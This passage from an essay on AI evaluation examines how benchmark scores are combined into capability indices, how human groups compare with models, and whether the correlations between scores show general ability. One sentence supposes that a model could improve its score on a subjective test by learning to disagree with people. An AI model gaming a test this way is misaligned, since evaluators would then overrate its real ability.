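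They then sorted the photographs by difficulty for machines, measured first by a classifier's confidence and then by how many classifiers were right. When machine accuracy rose by 50 percentage points, human accuracy rose by only about 4 to 6 points (the fitted slopes were 1.00 for machines and 0.11 and 0.08 for people). People made more errors than machines overall but were more accurate on photographs where the machines had little confidence.

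But when Liu and colleagues sorted photographs by how long people took to label them, or by how much people disagreed about them, both people and machines became less accurate as the difficulty for people rose.

The human slope may be too low as a measure of what people can do. An error rate of almost 18% on ten everyday classes suggests that some labellers were careless, and careless mistakes affect easy photographs as well as hard ones. The classifiers were also much simpler than current multimodal models. But the study still gives a clear reason not to use machine errors to decide what is hard for people, as happens when someone adds people to a scale like Epoch's.

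The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab treated groups of people as if they were models and entered their published scores into the framework of Ho and colleagues. When it included all the benchmarks, average people ranked above experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which ranked as hard in the framework because models had struggled with them, while the experts had taken difficult science tests.

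The lab then removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, mainly those that people find easy and models find hard. This put average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, domain experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53, with GPT-5 at 2.81. The resulting order is plausible, but removing tests on which people do unusually well also favours the models. Most groups had only two to four scores, and one score for the skilled generalists came from a single computer science student.

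In a follow-up, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the lab replaced the single scale with four. The new version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-scale version did. At the end of August 2026, it placed models and people as follows:

| Scale | Position of the leading models |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human group |
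| Long practical tasks | About level with skilled generalists |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had tested current models on them |

Even these positions are uncertain. The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, so it had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the leading models were still worse than average people at abstract puzzles, but close to passing every human group on long practical tasks.

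The evaluation organisation METR avoids part of this problem by measuring difficulty in human time. It records how long skilled people take on each task, fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, and reports the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. "Tasks that take a person two hours" is easier to understand than an error rate over an arbitrary mix, and Liu and colleagues' result gives some reason to prefer difficulty based on people. But the times come from a particular group of people, and a 50% success rate is far below what most employers would accept.

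### Whether many scores add up to general capability

Combining scores well doesn't help if the tests don't measure what their users think they measure. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people to answer items from nine benchmarks on social reasoning, morality, humour and similar subjects. On average, people's answers agreed with the benchmarks' labels 69.7% of the time. Agreement was 88% for simple ethical questions, but 45% for judging whether a remark was supportive, where random guessing would give 50%.

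People have an average error rate of about 30% against these labels. A model with an error rate of 5% would score far above human level, even though it would often give answers that many people reject. A model could lower its error rate on the test of supportive remarks by learning to disagree with people.

An agreement of 70% doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, though. If 70% of people chose the recorded answer on every item, a majority vote would match every label. An agreement of 45% is harder to explain this way. Ying and colleagues also chose these benchmarks because the answers are subjective, and they say their recommendations may not apply to tests such as mathematical theorem proving.

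The computer scientists Ernest Davis and Melanie Mitchell have raised a broader objection, which applies even when every label is right. Exams written for people leave out abilities that nearly all candidates have. A law exam doesn't test whether candidates can follow a conversation or notice that a story makes no sense. Someone who passes can almost certainly do both, so an employer can infer more from the result than the questions test. A machine can pass without those abilities, and its score then supports a much narrower conclusion than a person's.

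The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab found that models often solve doctoral-level chemistry problems but fail common-sense questions about time and space. A person who can solve the chemistry problems can presumably answer the common-sense questions too.

Defenders of general measures can reply that scores on different tests rise and fall together, so each score helps predict the others. Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.68 for pairs in the same category and 0.79 for pairs in different categories. The two figures may be switched, since one would expect a higher correlation within a category, but both are high. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. They report an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect prediction, compared with a median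 of 0.62 for single benchmarks.

This is good evidence that the scores reflect more than the quirks of individual tests. But part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* acknowledges. Suppose two skills have nothing in common except that developers improve both every year. If release date accounts for 80% of the variation in each skill, their correlation is 0.8 across all models but zero among models released at the same time.

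Researchers disagree about how many abilities the scores reflect. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study of language models found three underlying factors and another found one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a much smaller second one that was barely distinguishable from noise. The second component roughly separated models good at long practical tasks from those good at vision and mathematics.

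Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for the correlations. Models may have a general ability that helps with most tasks, or developers may work on many skills separately and improve them all with each release. If the second explanation is right, a high index is weak evidence of ability in a skill that developers have neglected.

Tests on unfamiliar tasks can help decide between them, and Epoch's results so far are mixed. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret and that developers probably didn't train them on, which suggests some general ability. But models showed little or no improvement when they repeatedly played a long strategy board game.

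The correlations only partly answer Davis's and Mitchell's objection. They show that a model that scores better than other models on known tests will probably also do better on similar tests. But an evaluator can't infer that the model has the abilities of a person with the same scores without knowing that abilities correlate in machines as they do in people. The results on common-sense questions and abstract puzzles suggest that they often don't.
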